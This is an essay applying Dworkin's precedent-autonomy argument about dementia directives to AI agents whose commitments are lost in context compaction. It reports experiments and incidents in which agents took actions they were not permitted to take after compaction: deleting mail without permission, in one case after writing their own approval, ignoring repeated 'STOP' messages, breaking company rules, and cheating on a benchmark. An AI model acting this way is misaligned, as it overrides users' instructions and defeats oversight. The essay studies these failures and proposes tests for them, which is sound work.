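# Where the dementia analogy fails for AI agents with recoverable earlier states

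## Precedent autonomy, memory compaction and the case to be decided

An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives while mentally competent about how others should treat them if they lose that competence. A familiar example is the living will, which lists the treatments a person would accept or refuse. Living wills raise few problems when the signer becomes permanently unconscious, but many when the signer develops dementia, goes on enjoying life, and seems to want the treatment they once refused. Philosophers use the term precedent autonomy for the authority that a person's past competent decisions have over their treatment after they lose competence, and they disagree about how much authority those decisions have.

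Something that looks similar now happens to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it use tools and work through a long task on its own. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When the window gets too full, the program replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the agent can continue working. Engineers call this compaction. An agent may make a commitment before compaction and then continue from a summary that omits or contradicts it. Whoever is responsible for the agent then has to decide whether it should follow the commitment or the summary.

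It is often possible to go back to an earlier AI agent and ask it again, because a transcript or a saved state may still exist, whereas nobody can do this with the person who signed a living will. Bringing the earlier agent back may remove the problem that living wills raise, but it can also leave the decision-maker with two agents that run on the same model and give opposite verdicts.

### Dworkin's defence of precedent autonomy

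The best-known defence of precedent autonomy is *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin first rejects the evidentiary view, a popular account of why we should respect decisions that look bad for the people who make them. On this view, people usually know their own interests better than others do, so a general rule of deferring to them works out better than interfering case by case. Dworkin thinks this account fails even for healthy adults. Autonomy covers smoking, even though many smokers agree that it is bad for them and would rather stop. It also covers a patient who refuses treatment because someone else needs it more. These smokers and the patient don't claim to be serving their own interests, so the reason to respect their decisions can't be that they know those interests best.

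Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, on which autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping their life according to their own sense of character and conviction. The right to autonomy protects the capacity to do this, even when the resulting decisions are weak, capricious or inconsistent. Someone fanatical about their health who still smokes keeps the right to smoke because they have that capacity, whether or not they use it well.

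The two views disagree about living wills. If decisions deserve respect only as evidence of the decider's interests, a living will is poor evidence, because the signer has never had dementia and their preferences will almost certainly have changed by the time it applies. On the integrity view, a living will deserves substantial weight because the signer is judging what shape their life as a whole should have, and they would lose control of part of that life if they couldn't decide how its last stage should go.

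Dworkin's argument also depends on what kind of competence the patient has lost. He means a general ability to see single decisions in the light of a whole life and its convictions, not competence at particular tasks, which varies among healthy people too. A patient who can no longer manage complicated business affairs may still be able to decide whether to stay at home. People with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable still have the general ability, but people whose demands systematically contradict one another do not, however firmly they express each one. In an appendix note, Dworkin denies that a patient who becomes lucid at intervals, wanting something different each time, has the capacity "periodically", because it is a capacity to give structure to a continuing life. This remark is hard to apply to agents that an operator can stop, copy and restart at will.

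A later decision countermands an earlier one if it has the authority to cancel it. Dworkin argues that a later plea has this authority only when it is a fresh exercise of autonomy by someone still in charge of their life. On this account, a person who has lost the capacity for autonomy can want something new without cancelling what they decided before. The opposing view is that autonomy concerns what a person wants now, so any later wish cancels an earlier one. Past decisions would then be only evidence of present wishes, and precedent autonomy would be an illusion. Dworkin supports his account with cases of a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion that he had earlier refused.

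He concludes that past competent decisions about treatment in dementia bind others even against the patient's present desires, provided the person did not change their mind "while he was still in charge of his own life". For a human patient, only a change of mind before the dementia counts, and after a certain date no such change can occur. If somebody can run an agent's earlier state again, it is much less clear that the time for such a change has passed.

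Dworkin acknowledges the harsh result that doctors respect a patient's autonomy when they follow a directive signed years before and let the patient die, even as the patient pleads to live. He allows that people may be unable to refuse such a plea, or may have good reasons to grant it, but on his view granting it would override the patient's autonomy.

The right also applies only when there is evidence of an actual past decision, made with the patient's present circumstances in mind. Dworkin contrasts this with what lawyers call substituted judgment, in which a surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have if competent. For example, a family persuaded a judge to end treatment by describing how much the patient had enjoyed physical activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* instead treats precedent autonomy as the subset of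 substituted judgments that carry out a real earlier decision. In the orthodox legal ordering, a surrogate follows a directive if there is one, reconstructs the patient's choice if there isn't, and relies on the patient's best interests only when too little is known to reconstruct that choice.

Dworkin's sharper distinction, between actual and inferred decisions, is more useful for agents. On his account, only an actual decision can support a claim of precedent autonomy. A commitment found in an old transcript can count as one, but inferring from the general pattern of an agent's work that it would have made the commitment is at most substituted judgment.

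### Margo

The later discussion centers on a case from Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993), as described in Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022). As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what seemed a random order, and did not appear to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin then imagined that Margo had, years earlier, signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now falls ill with something treatable.

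On the integrity view, respect for autonomy favours the directive. Dworkin also denies that concern for Margo's welfare favours treating her. He divides interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are interests in doing things because one likes the experience, and Margo plainly has those. Critical interests are the ones whose satisfaction makes a life better as a whole, and they rest on a person's own judgment of what makes a life good. Margo can no longer form an opinion about her critical interests, but Dworkin holds that she still has them, because they concern the whole of her life, and that the directive is her last competent statement of what they are.

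Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, identifies two premises that this argument needs. Critical interests must matter more than experiential ones, and satisfying a desire must be able to benefit someone who feels no satisfaction or no longer has the desire. If both premises hold, letting Margo die is best for her, so autonomy and beneficence support the same decision.

Hawkins rejects the argument. She imagines a patient, Rupina, who is content, enjoys her days and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would obviously be good for her. On this view, past desires do not count towards a person's present welfare. Hawkins adds that this does not settle what moral force the directive has. If she is right, respecting Margo's past choice again conflicts with doing what is good for her, and somebody has to resolve that conflict.

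The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska makes a criticism that bears more directly on agents. She points out that Dworkin's capacity for autonomy has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates as the ability to value and the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value but can no longer act on their values, largely because their short-term memory fails. They may still care deeply about their families but be too confused to work out what to do about it. Jaworska argues that valuing is enough to give their present wishes authority, and that a surrogate can help them act on their values. Carter gives a different reason for letting present wishes count. Values can change over a life and still be the person's own, so a directive should stay open to being overruled. Neither argument refutes the integrity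 view outright, but together they show that it matters a great deal which capacity a person has lost. Losing memory alone may not be enough to give earlier wishes authority over present ones.

Every position described so far assumes that the patient and the signer are one person, which some theories of identity deny.

### What happens when an agent compacts

An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's abilities and dispositions, and compaction does not change them. The context is everything the model reads before producing its next step, including instructions, documents, the results of tool calls and its own earlier output. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the history and triggers compaction.

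The process starts as the context fills up. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude AI models, each message and response adds to the window, and earlier turns stay there in full, up to a maximum of 1,000,000 tokens. Quality suffers well before the maximum. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, cite falls in accuracy of 14 to 85% as contexts lengthen, even when all the relevant information is still present. So an agent with its whole history in view has more information but does not always reason better, which is a reason not to assume that it is the authority on anything.

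Next the context crosses a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can have the service compact automatically at a token count they choose or request a summary at any time. An earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Compaction*, gave a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of 90% of the context window for agents built with the company's tools.

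Then a model writes the summary. This model, the summariser, is often the agent's own, though Docker lets developers use a different one, usually cheaper and faster. What the summariser keeps depends partly on its prompt. Under the default prompt in Anthropic's earlier documentation, the summary is meant to provide continuity, so that the model can make further progress on the task, and should contain anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A good summariser could read that as covering constraints, meaning standing rules on how a task may be done rather than what it should produce. But the prompt does not mention constraints or commitments that the agent itself has made. Developers can replace the whole prompt with their own.

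Finally, the harness drops the old context and the agent resumes from the summary, on the same weights. The developer can choose to keep some of the recent text word for word. The earlier agent is the agent before a given compaction, with its full context, and the later agent is the one that continues from the summary. These labels mark two stages of a process and leave open whether there are two agents in any deeper sense.

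Chen and colleagues call the handoff irreversible because every later step depends on the summary, so the later agent's behaviour can't serve as a check on whether the summary was right. In one of their traces, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. After it finished the first file, the summary described the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the code. Nothing in its context would have revealed the mistake. Researchers have begun to measure how often such losses occur.

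Compaction that is irreversible for the running agent need not be irreversible for the people operating it, though. TanStack's *Compaction*, the documentation of a software library for building chat applications, describes a design in which compaction rewrites only what the model sees and leaves the stored transcript unchanged, so the operator can still read what the earlier agent wrote. Other designs make checking harder. OpenAI's developer guide describes a compacted item that the company encrypts and does not intend people to read, so a developer can't check whether it preserves a commitment.

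### Why people reach for the word "dementia"

An agent that repeats finished steps, reports things it never did and forgets what it was for does resemble a person with a failing memory. Tajti (2026), in *Discrete and Continuous Memory Architectures to Prevent Digital Dementia in LLM Agents*, a conference abstract, makes the resemblance explicit and pairs five clinical symptoms with five agent failures. Short-term memory loss corresponds to information dropping out of the context, executive dysfunction to drifting from the goal, confabulation to references to actions that the agent never performed, temporal disorientation to repeating completed steps, and loss of procedural memory to a failure to reuse methods that had worked. The abstract then defines a score for a task of $T$ steps, where $f_i(T)$ is the number of times symptom $i$ occurs:

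$$\mathrm{DDI}(T)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{f_i(T)}{T}$$

An agent that showed a total of ten symptoms over 50 steps would score 0.04. This score is a reasonable way to compare memory designs, which is Tajti's purpose. It can't support the moral analogy, because it counts failures regardless of their cause. A person with Alzheimer's and a healthy person who has mislaid their notes may each do a job twice, but nobody would suggest that losing the notes gives the healthy person's past decisions authority over their present ones.

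Dworkin's argument was about patients, and three features of their situation need checking before anyone applies it to agents.

One difference is capacity. Dworkin gives the earlier Margo authority over the later one because the later Margo has lost a general ability. Compaction leaves the weights unchanged, so a later agent may reason as well as the earlier one and simply know less. If so, its decisions look more like those of someone who is still in charge and can override earlier instructions. But an agent that doesn't know about a commitment has hardly changed its mind about it.

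The analogy fails most visibly on recoverability. Doctors treat the competent Margo as gone for good, and anyone who speaks on her behalf is interpreting a document. An operator who has kept the transcript, or a checkpoint (a saved state from which an agent can be restarted), may be able to run the earlier agent again, which is called re-instantiation, and ask it the question.

The remaining difference is that people choose what an agent loses, whereas no one picks which of Margo's convictions will fade. With compaction, someone sets the threshold, selects the summariser, writes its prompt or accepts the default, and decides whether to keep the old text. People make most of these choices to reduce cost or increase speed, without considering the agent's commitments. But an operator could also arrange for an inconvenient commitment to disappear and then point out that the later agent no longer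 holds it, which has no counterpart in Alzheimer's disease.

### The archive agent

In an invented example, an archive asks an agent to prepare a collection of donated correspondence for publication. The agent has a context window of 1,000,000 tokens, which is ordinary for late 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists that size for most of the company's recent models. The agent reads 600,000 tokens of donors' letters, roughly 1,500 pages. While reading, it decides not to publish one family's letters, although nobody asked it to consider whether to withhold any.

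As the work continues, the harness repeatedly compacts the context. Four compactions after the resolution, the summary contains the line "publish the remaining letters" but doesn't mention the family. The agent's current work fills 550,000 tokens, and its next step is to publish the letters.

The letters and the current work total 1,150,000 tokens, which is 150,000 more than the window holds. Either fits by itself, but no single run of the agent can have both in full, so there is no neutral, fully informed version of it to appeal to unless somebody first shortens one or the other.

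"The remaining letters" is also ambiguous. It could mean every letter the archive has not yet published, or it could be short for a longer phrase that meant the letters left after the family's had been set aside. The later agent reads only the summary, so it cannot tell which.

The example differs from Margo's case in one way unrelated to memory. Her directive concerns her own treatment, whereas the archive agent's resolution concerns what it will do with other people's letters. The resolution is therefore not strictly an advance directive, and the family, the donors and the archive have the most at stake. In both cases, an earlier stage decides something, a later stage inclines the other way, and someone must say whether the earlier decision still holds. Arguments that rest on this shared structure may transfer from patients to agents, but those that rest on a person's special claim over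 their own body and life need further support to transfer.

Suppose instead that the restriction came from the archive's owner, who told the agent at the start not to publish that family's letters. The summary loses it in the same way, and the later agent is in the same state. The moral question is different, though, because the restriction rests on the owner's authority rather than the agent's. It does not lapse when the agent loses track of it, any more than an employer's instruction lapses when a clerk mislays the memo. Only the owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can countermand it. The case therefore involves neither precedent autonomy nor a contest between an earlier and a later agent. The operator should restore the instruction and, if there is any doubt whether it still stands, ask the owner.

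People could easily confuse the two cases. An old transcript may contain the sentence "the family's letters are not for publication" without showing whether the agent was recording an order or its own conclusion. It's worth finding out which first, since an order comes from an identifiable owner who can usually answer questions about it.

The agent's own commitment is a harder case. It matters morally in its own right, as Margo's directive does, only if the agent has autonomy or interests of its own. On the integrity view, the agent would need something like a life to shape and convictions to guide it. On Dworkin's welfare argument, it would need critical interests that the later agent's conduct could set back. Whether any present AI system meets either condition is disputed, and compaction doesn't settle the question. If no agent does, overriding the archive agent's resolution wrongs nobody,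 except perhaps the family whose letters go online.

Whoever runs the archive must still decide whether to publish the letters. The evidentiary view, which Dworkin found too weak to explain human autonomy, is useful here because an earlier decision can be good evidence about what to do even if the agent that made it has no claim to respect. It may be better evidence than a living will, since a person signing a living will has no first-hand knowledge of the condition they are deciding about, whereas the archive agent had the letters in front of it when it made its resolution. The later agent has not read them, but it has information about what has happened since, and some of that may be a good reason to publish. For example, the family might have given its consent during the third stretch of work. How far the operator should trust each agent depends on what the later one has lost.

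## Checking whether the later agent has lost capacity or only information

Precedent autonomy gives a person's past decisions authority because the person can no longer govern their own life. So we need to know how compaction affected the later agent before asking whether the archive agent's resolution still binds. Compaction may have made the agent worse at deciding, or it may have left the agent equally capable but with poorer information. Either change could lead it to publish the letters, so we can't tell which occurred from publication alone.

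### Two tests of lost capacity

Dworkin sets the threshold at the loss of a general ability, not at failure in one kind of decision. In his later definition of that ability, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomous people can act from "genuine preference or character or conviction" or from a sense of who they are.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska accepts most of Dworkin's two arguments for following the earlier wishes but rejects a crucial premise in each. His welfare argument assumes that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and his autonomy argument assumes that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She denies both premises by appealing to the capacity to value, which on her account does not require a conception of one's life as a whole. Dworkin's test does require one, so a patient who fails his test may still pass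 hers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who prized her independence above everything and refused in advance to have her life prolonged with Alzheimer's disease. In the middle stages of the disease she no longer cares about independence but still values her family ties. On Dworkin's test her earlier refusal stands, because she is too confused to run her life by any values. On Jaworska's test her attachment to her family gives her a present interest in living, and that interest has authority.

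According to *The problem of value change*, a paper on advance directives in dementia, the bioethicist Jongsma and colleagues think people with dementia can have wishes but probably can't value anything. They distinguish wishes, which arise from moment to moment, from preferences, which grow out of values developed over time. The paper calls their conclusion premature because it assumes that values must be developed and reflected on over time, and a person with a failing memory may still be able to judge what is best for them.

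Nobody has established that an AI agent has convictions or values in the sense these philosophers intend. The diagnosis is still possible because it compares two stages of one process. If the earlier agent had the relevant capacity, the operator needs to know whether compaction removed it. Otherwise, the agent resembles a patient who was never competent and so has no past autonomy to respect.

For an agent, Dworkin's test is roughly whether it can still apply its standing commitments to a single decision. Its weights are the same as before, which is a reason to expect that it can. Hawkins describes her patient Rupina as having lost the sense of herself as someone with "a whole life, a past joined to a future", and an agent that resumes from a few hundred words of summary also has little of its own past to work with. But the agent may be able to use its lost text as soon as it gets it back,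 whereas reading Margo her old diaries would not restore her ability to judge her life as a whole.

Jaworska's test is whether the agent still has whatever served as its values. Dispositions trained into the weights are still there. A concern that the agent took up during the task existed only in its context, so it disappears if the summary leaves it out. Jaworska would have a surrogate help a patient who can no longer act on her values. For an agent, much of that help may consist of restoring the omitted sentence to its context.

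Both tests therefore lead to the question of whether restoring the missing text also restores the old behaviour. We can test this experimentally, at least for rules that somebody gave the agent.

### The same agent with and without the rule

The most direct evidence comes from Shiyang Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026). Each test episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule if carried out in the obvious way. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, for example an outside address in the recipient field, so the main result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's answer. In the main experiment, Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

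No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen ran the tasks without ever stating a rule, the agents took the forbidden action 47% of the time. In five of the nine tasks, that action was ordinary and helpful, and was wrong only because of the rule.

A separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary had dropped it. These figures combine ordinary compaction with episodes in which Chen had tampered with the context. Three judge models later re-scored 81 compaction episodes by majority vote, with nearly the same result. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63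 where it did not.

A split like this could still mislead, because summarisers may keep rules in the cases where agents would have behaved well anyway. Chen dealt with this by editing a summary. When GLM-5.1 continued from a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen added the rule to the same summary and kept the model and request the same, the rate fell to 0%.

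Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. Each figure below covers 15 episodes on the five tasks with company-specific rules and gives the share in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

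GLM had one violation in 15 when it read its own summaries and eight in 15 when it read DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not. The table supports the claim about the summariser better than the claim about the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, the three agents' violation rates ranged from 33% to 93%, so models clearly differ in how they behave without an instruction to hold back. But GLM's rate rose from 7% to 53% because it read different summaries, not because it became a less capable model.

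The text can also mislead the agent. DeepSeek broke the rules in 59% of episodes after compaction, but in only 37% when nobody had ever stated them. Chen suggests that the summary presents the pending task as routine and leaves out the rule against it. Each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the difference is about six episodes, which is weak evidence on its own. But it fits the *Slipstream* trace in which a summary widened the agent's task to include files it was supposed to leave alone. An agent misled in this way has a false belief about its instructions, which is still a defect in its information.

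### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that can manage a person's mail and calendar, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small trial inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. She had to run to her computer to stop the deletions. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

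The lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. Yue's screenshot shows her telling it "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, while it kept issuing commands. Perhaps the model had not yet received those messages when it wrote its next command. If it had received them, missing information can't fully explain its behavior.

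Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave a gpt-oss-120b agent a mailbox of 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to review them all and suggest deletions, but not to delete anything until told. The agent had a working delete tool with no approval step. The harness compacted the context once, when it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then said something like "Keep going." None of the scripted messages authorised a deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 compacted sessions with five different phrases, for a total of 100 continuations.

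The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted mail without permission in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. These rates are close to Chen's for a different set of tasks. Because the 100 sessions share 20 summaries, they provide less evidence than 100 sessions with separate summaries would.

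The summariser's prompt in this experiment had a section headed "Constraints & Preferences" and asked for any requirements the user had mentioned. The summariser still lost the instruction three times out of four, which suggests that a summary can omit constraints even when the prompt asks for them.

Wang and colleagues also ran a broader test. They gave the agent one of six standing instructions, such as drafting emails for the user instead of sending them, and later gave it a request to which the instruction applied. A judge model scored the agent's free response or tool call.

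| What the agent had in its context | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| Full history, instruction never given | 27.8% |
| Full history, including the instruction | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the instruction added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the agent behaved much as if it had never received the instruction. When it was given the instruction again, it complied almost every time, which would be hard to explain if compaction had damaged its ability to follow a rule. Two other models, tested with multiple-choice questions, also complied more than 99% of the time when the instruction appeared after the summary.

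In the second row, the agent with its entire history complied in fewer than three cases out of four, worse than the compacted agent that had just received a reminder. An instruction 100,000 tokens back is easy to overlook even when it's still in the context window. The earlier agent had access to its commitments but didn't always act on them. This matters for the question of authority, because an operator who treats the earlier agent as the more competent of the two may be wrong.

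### Rules lost over many compactions

The archive agent lost its resolution after four compactions, and long tasks can involve many more. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents on hours-long jobs. In one, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and observed behaviour. Three rules guard against cheating: the agent must not copy the existing program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, at the beginning, so after compaction the agent knows them only if its summary repeats them.

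The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing in the process restores a missing rule. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never lost all three. Chen also saw the effect in conduct, where violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

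Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, from which a model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary lost 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to touch. Wang and colleagues similarly found that instructions about process were among those that summaries kept least often.

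Salle and colleagues think that a summariser keeps what the agent needs in order to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. A requirement about the product also leaves traces in the files, where the agent can read it again, but a prohibition usually leaves none because obeying it produces nothing. The archive agent's resolution has this weakness because it was a decision to leave something alone, and the only sign of it in the archive's files would be that some letters had not yet appeared.

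A rough calculation shows how quickly this adds up. If every summary dropped a limit of this kind with a probability of 36.8%, and no dropped limit ever came back, the chance of surviving four compactions would be

$$(1-0.368)^4 \approx 0.16$$

The true figure could be higher, since a limit stated clearly in one summary may be easier to keep in the next. Still, the loss in the archive example could have happened without any unusual malfunction.

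The researchers forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, which changed GPT-5.4's average from about 15 compactions per run to about two. Scores for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed little on reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. Results on a third benchmark were too noisy to interpret. These agents steadily lost rules but remained about as capable as before, whereas a dementia patient who has forgotten a promise has usually also lost some of the ability to understand it when someone repeats it.

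But task scores measure skill, which is only part of what the philosophers mean by capacity. *The ability to value*, a paper on assessing patients, criticizes the standard clinical criteria for a similar omission. It describes a severely depressed young person who refuses life-saving treatment. The patient understands the facts, reasons about the consequences and states a clear preference, but a doctor may still reasonably doubt their capacity because the illness may have impaired their ability to value. Similarly, high scores on programming tasks show that the later agent can still solve problems, but not whether it would still care about the family's privacy if someone described the letters to it.

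### Why trained norms outlast stated rules

Chen's nine tasks give some evidence on that point because they included two kinds of rule. Five were arbitrary company policies, such as writing only in English or spending no more than $100 without approval. Four were norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of the safety norms by 6.

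Compaction edits the context but not the weights, so its effect on a rule depends on where the rule is held. Suppose training has made a model likely to refuse to disclose a social security number. That tendency is in the weights and applies to whatever text the model reads, so a written rule against disclosure adds little, and the summary can drop it without changing what the agent does. General training could not have produced a rule that reports must go through a particular channel, since another company might have the opposite rule. The agent's compliance with that rule therefore depends entirely on the sentence in the context.

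Violations of trained norms rose by 14 points for deleting a production database and by 10 points for reading a secret key, though with 21 episodes per task, these increases amount to about three and two more violations. Violations didn't rise for disclosing social security numbers or switching off audit logs.

So if anything in an agent corresponds to lasting character, compaction mostly leaves it in place. That counts in the later agent's favour on Jaworska's test. It also partly answers an objection modelled on Jongsma's, that a later agent has only passing inclinations produced by its latest summary. The inclination to publish the remaining letters may well be passing, but the tendency to protect private information is not.

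It also suggests which of the archive agent's commitments would have to be recovered. If the archive agent withheld the family's letters because they contained identity numbers, the later agent would probably refuse to publish them as soon as it opened them. But suppose the reason was that a remark in one letter changed the meaning of thirty others. No trained norm will reproduce that conclusion, so the later agent would have to read the letters again or find a record of the reasoning.

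### Evidence that some ability is lost too

Wang and colleagues repeated their inbox experiment from the same summaries and mailbox, but this time they restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, compared with 0 before compaction. In one failure, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, eventually deleting eight messages.

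These agents had the rule and broke it, so a missing rule can't explain the 13 sessions. There are at least three other explanations. First, the summary was still in place, and in at least one session it had redescribed the job as deleting promotional mail and spam, so the rule may have contradicted the agent's own account of the task. Second, the agent had lost everything else, including its earlier replies, in which it had only made suggestions. Third, before compaction the agent had read only part of the inbox and had less reason to think it was time to act, so the comparison with that period is not quite fair. In the first two explanations, the agent still lacks good information, but it lacks more than a single sentence. None of the three involves damage to the model, although the experiment can't rule out some lasting effect of working from a summary.

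Compliance was 99.7% in the broader test, where the agent faced one request immediately after reading the rule, but 87% in the inbox, where it kept working for many steps with nobody watching. So an agent may be able to apply a rule when a request calls for it, yet fail to keep to it over a long task. Keeping to one's convictions over time is closer to what Dworkin means by integrity than giving the right answer once.

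GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case of declining ability. On the task of reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 when Salle and colleagues compacted its context at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when they did so at 260,000 or more. Across all their tasks, its results began to fall after about eight compactions, and by 16 or more they were roughly 0.10 below the average for the same task. GPT-5.4 showed no such decline. Compaction may not explain all of the decline across tasks, because an agent that gets stuck and keeps rerunning the same checks also compacts more often. The drop from 0.60 to 0.38 is stronger evidence because the researchers set the thresholds themselves. When they saved the full history to a file where the agent could look it up, its score fell further, to about 0.24.

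Yet the same model performed steadily across thresholds when rebuilding programs, where nearly everything it needed was in its files. That suggests it had trouble picking up its work from a summary, which is a real but narrow weakness. On Dworkin's account, patients don't lose authority over their lives because they fail at some tasks, and an agent should not lose its standing because of a dip on one benchmark. Salle and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may have avoided this dip because newer models write better summaries or because they have had more training in continuing from them, but their data don't show which.

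The line between ability and information is also less sharp for an agent than for a person. A person who learns a trade stores the skill in their brain. An agent that has spent 600,000 tokens learning to understand the handwriting and family jokes in one donor's letters holds that skill in its context, and compaction can remove it. The later agent would then be worse at judging those letters, even though its weights had not changed. Adding one sentence back to its context would not restore the skill, but adding the letters back might.

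Some rule-breaking has nothing to do with compaction. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, while the agents still had all three rules in context. So an operator who finds that a later agent has broken a commitment should check whether the earlier agent was keeping it.

The evidence favours missing or distorted information as the usual explanation, in agents whose general abilities are mostly intact. If that is true of the archive agent, Dworkin's reason for letting past decisions govern the present does not apply to it. The agent has the standing to overrule the resolution, but it hasn't yet done so because it never considered the resolution.

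### Commitments the agent made itself

All three studies tested rules that came from someone other than the agent. Chen used company policies and safety norms, Wang and colleagues defined constraints as user instructions, and Salle and colleagues used benchmark rules and user requests. None tested a resolution that the agent formed on its own, which is the kind at issue in the archive.

*Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise what they can't deliver, notes that early theories of software agents treated commitment as persistence in one's own intentions. It cites two recent benchmarks, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, that test whether a language-model agent later acts on an intention. Summaries in the coding sessions treated requirements and prohibitions differently, so results on remembering to do something may not apply to remembering not to do it.

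Summaries could lose an agent's own commitments more often than a user's instructions. In the inbox experiment, the summariser is prompted to list constraints "mentioned by user", and nobody mentioned the family's letters to the archive agent. But it is also prompted to list key decisions and the reasons for them, and the prompt Salle and colleagues used covers important technical decisions and why the agent made them. A commitment recorded as a decision might therefore survive better than an instruction. Wang and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes repeat a constraint while they work, which gives the summariser more chances to keep it. Until someone measures this directly, the loss rates for instructions are the best available guide to the loss rates for commitments, though not a very good one.

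### Restoring the lost text

The experiments suggest a test that an operator can run on a single agent. The operator stops the agent before the disputed step and disables any tool that could do something irreversible. The operator then runs the agent forward from its current summary several times and records what it does. Next, the operator adds the missing text to the end of the context, word for word, changing nothing else, and runs the agent forward the same number of times. This requires a copy of the text, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that an agent can keep its full history in storage even though the model no longer reads it.

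An operator can learn very little from one run of each kind. In the inbox experiment, the compacted agent behaved properly in 70 of 100 sessions without any reminder. If an agent misbehaves 30% of the time, the chance that it behaves properly in ten independent runs is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so ten runs will usually reveal the problem. Confirming that the restored text has fixed it takes more runs. An agent that still misbehaves 13% of the time will get through ten runs without a fault about 25% of the time, and through thirty about 1.5% of the time. Each run should also continue for many steps, since an agent that follows the rule immediately after reading it may stop doing so later.

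If restoring the text changes the agent's conduct, the agent was missing information and need not be treated as incapable. If its conduct stays the same, the operator has to find out why. The agent may have considered the commitment and decided against it, in which case it should be able to say what it now knows that justifies the decision. Or it may agree with the commitment and break it anyway, as the agent did when it asked for permission and deleted mail in the same step. To distinguish a faulty summary from a weakness in the model, the operator can give the same text to a new run of the model with a short, accurate description of the task. If the new run keeps the commitment, the summary was probably at fault. If the new run also breaks it, the model probably had the weakness before compaction, and the earlier agent probably shared it.

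The archive can easily run this test by adding a note that the agent had decided not to publish the family's letters, which would take perhaps thirty tokens. But the note leaves out the correspondence behind that decision, which won't fit in the agent's context alongside its current work. If the agent then withholds the letters, it may be deferring to the note rather than judging the letters for itself.

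## Finding out which earlier states can be recovered

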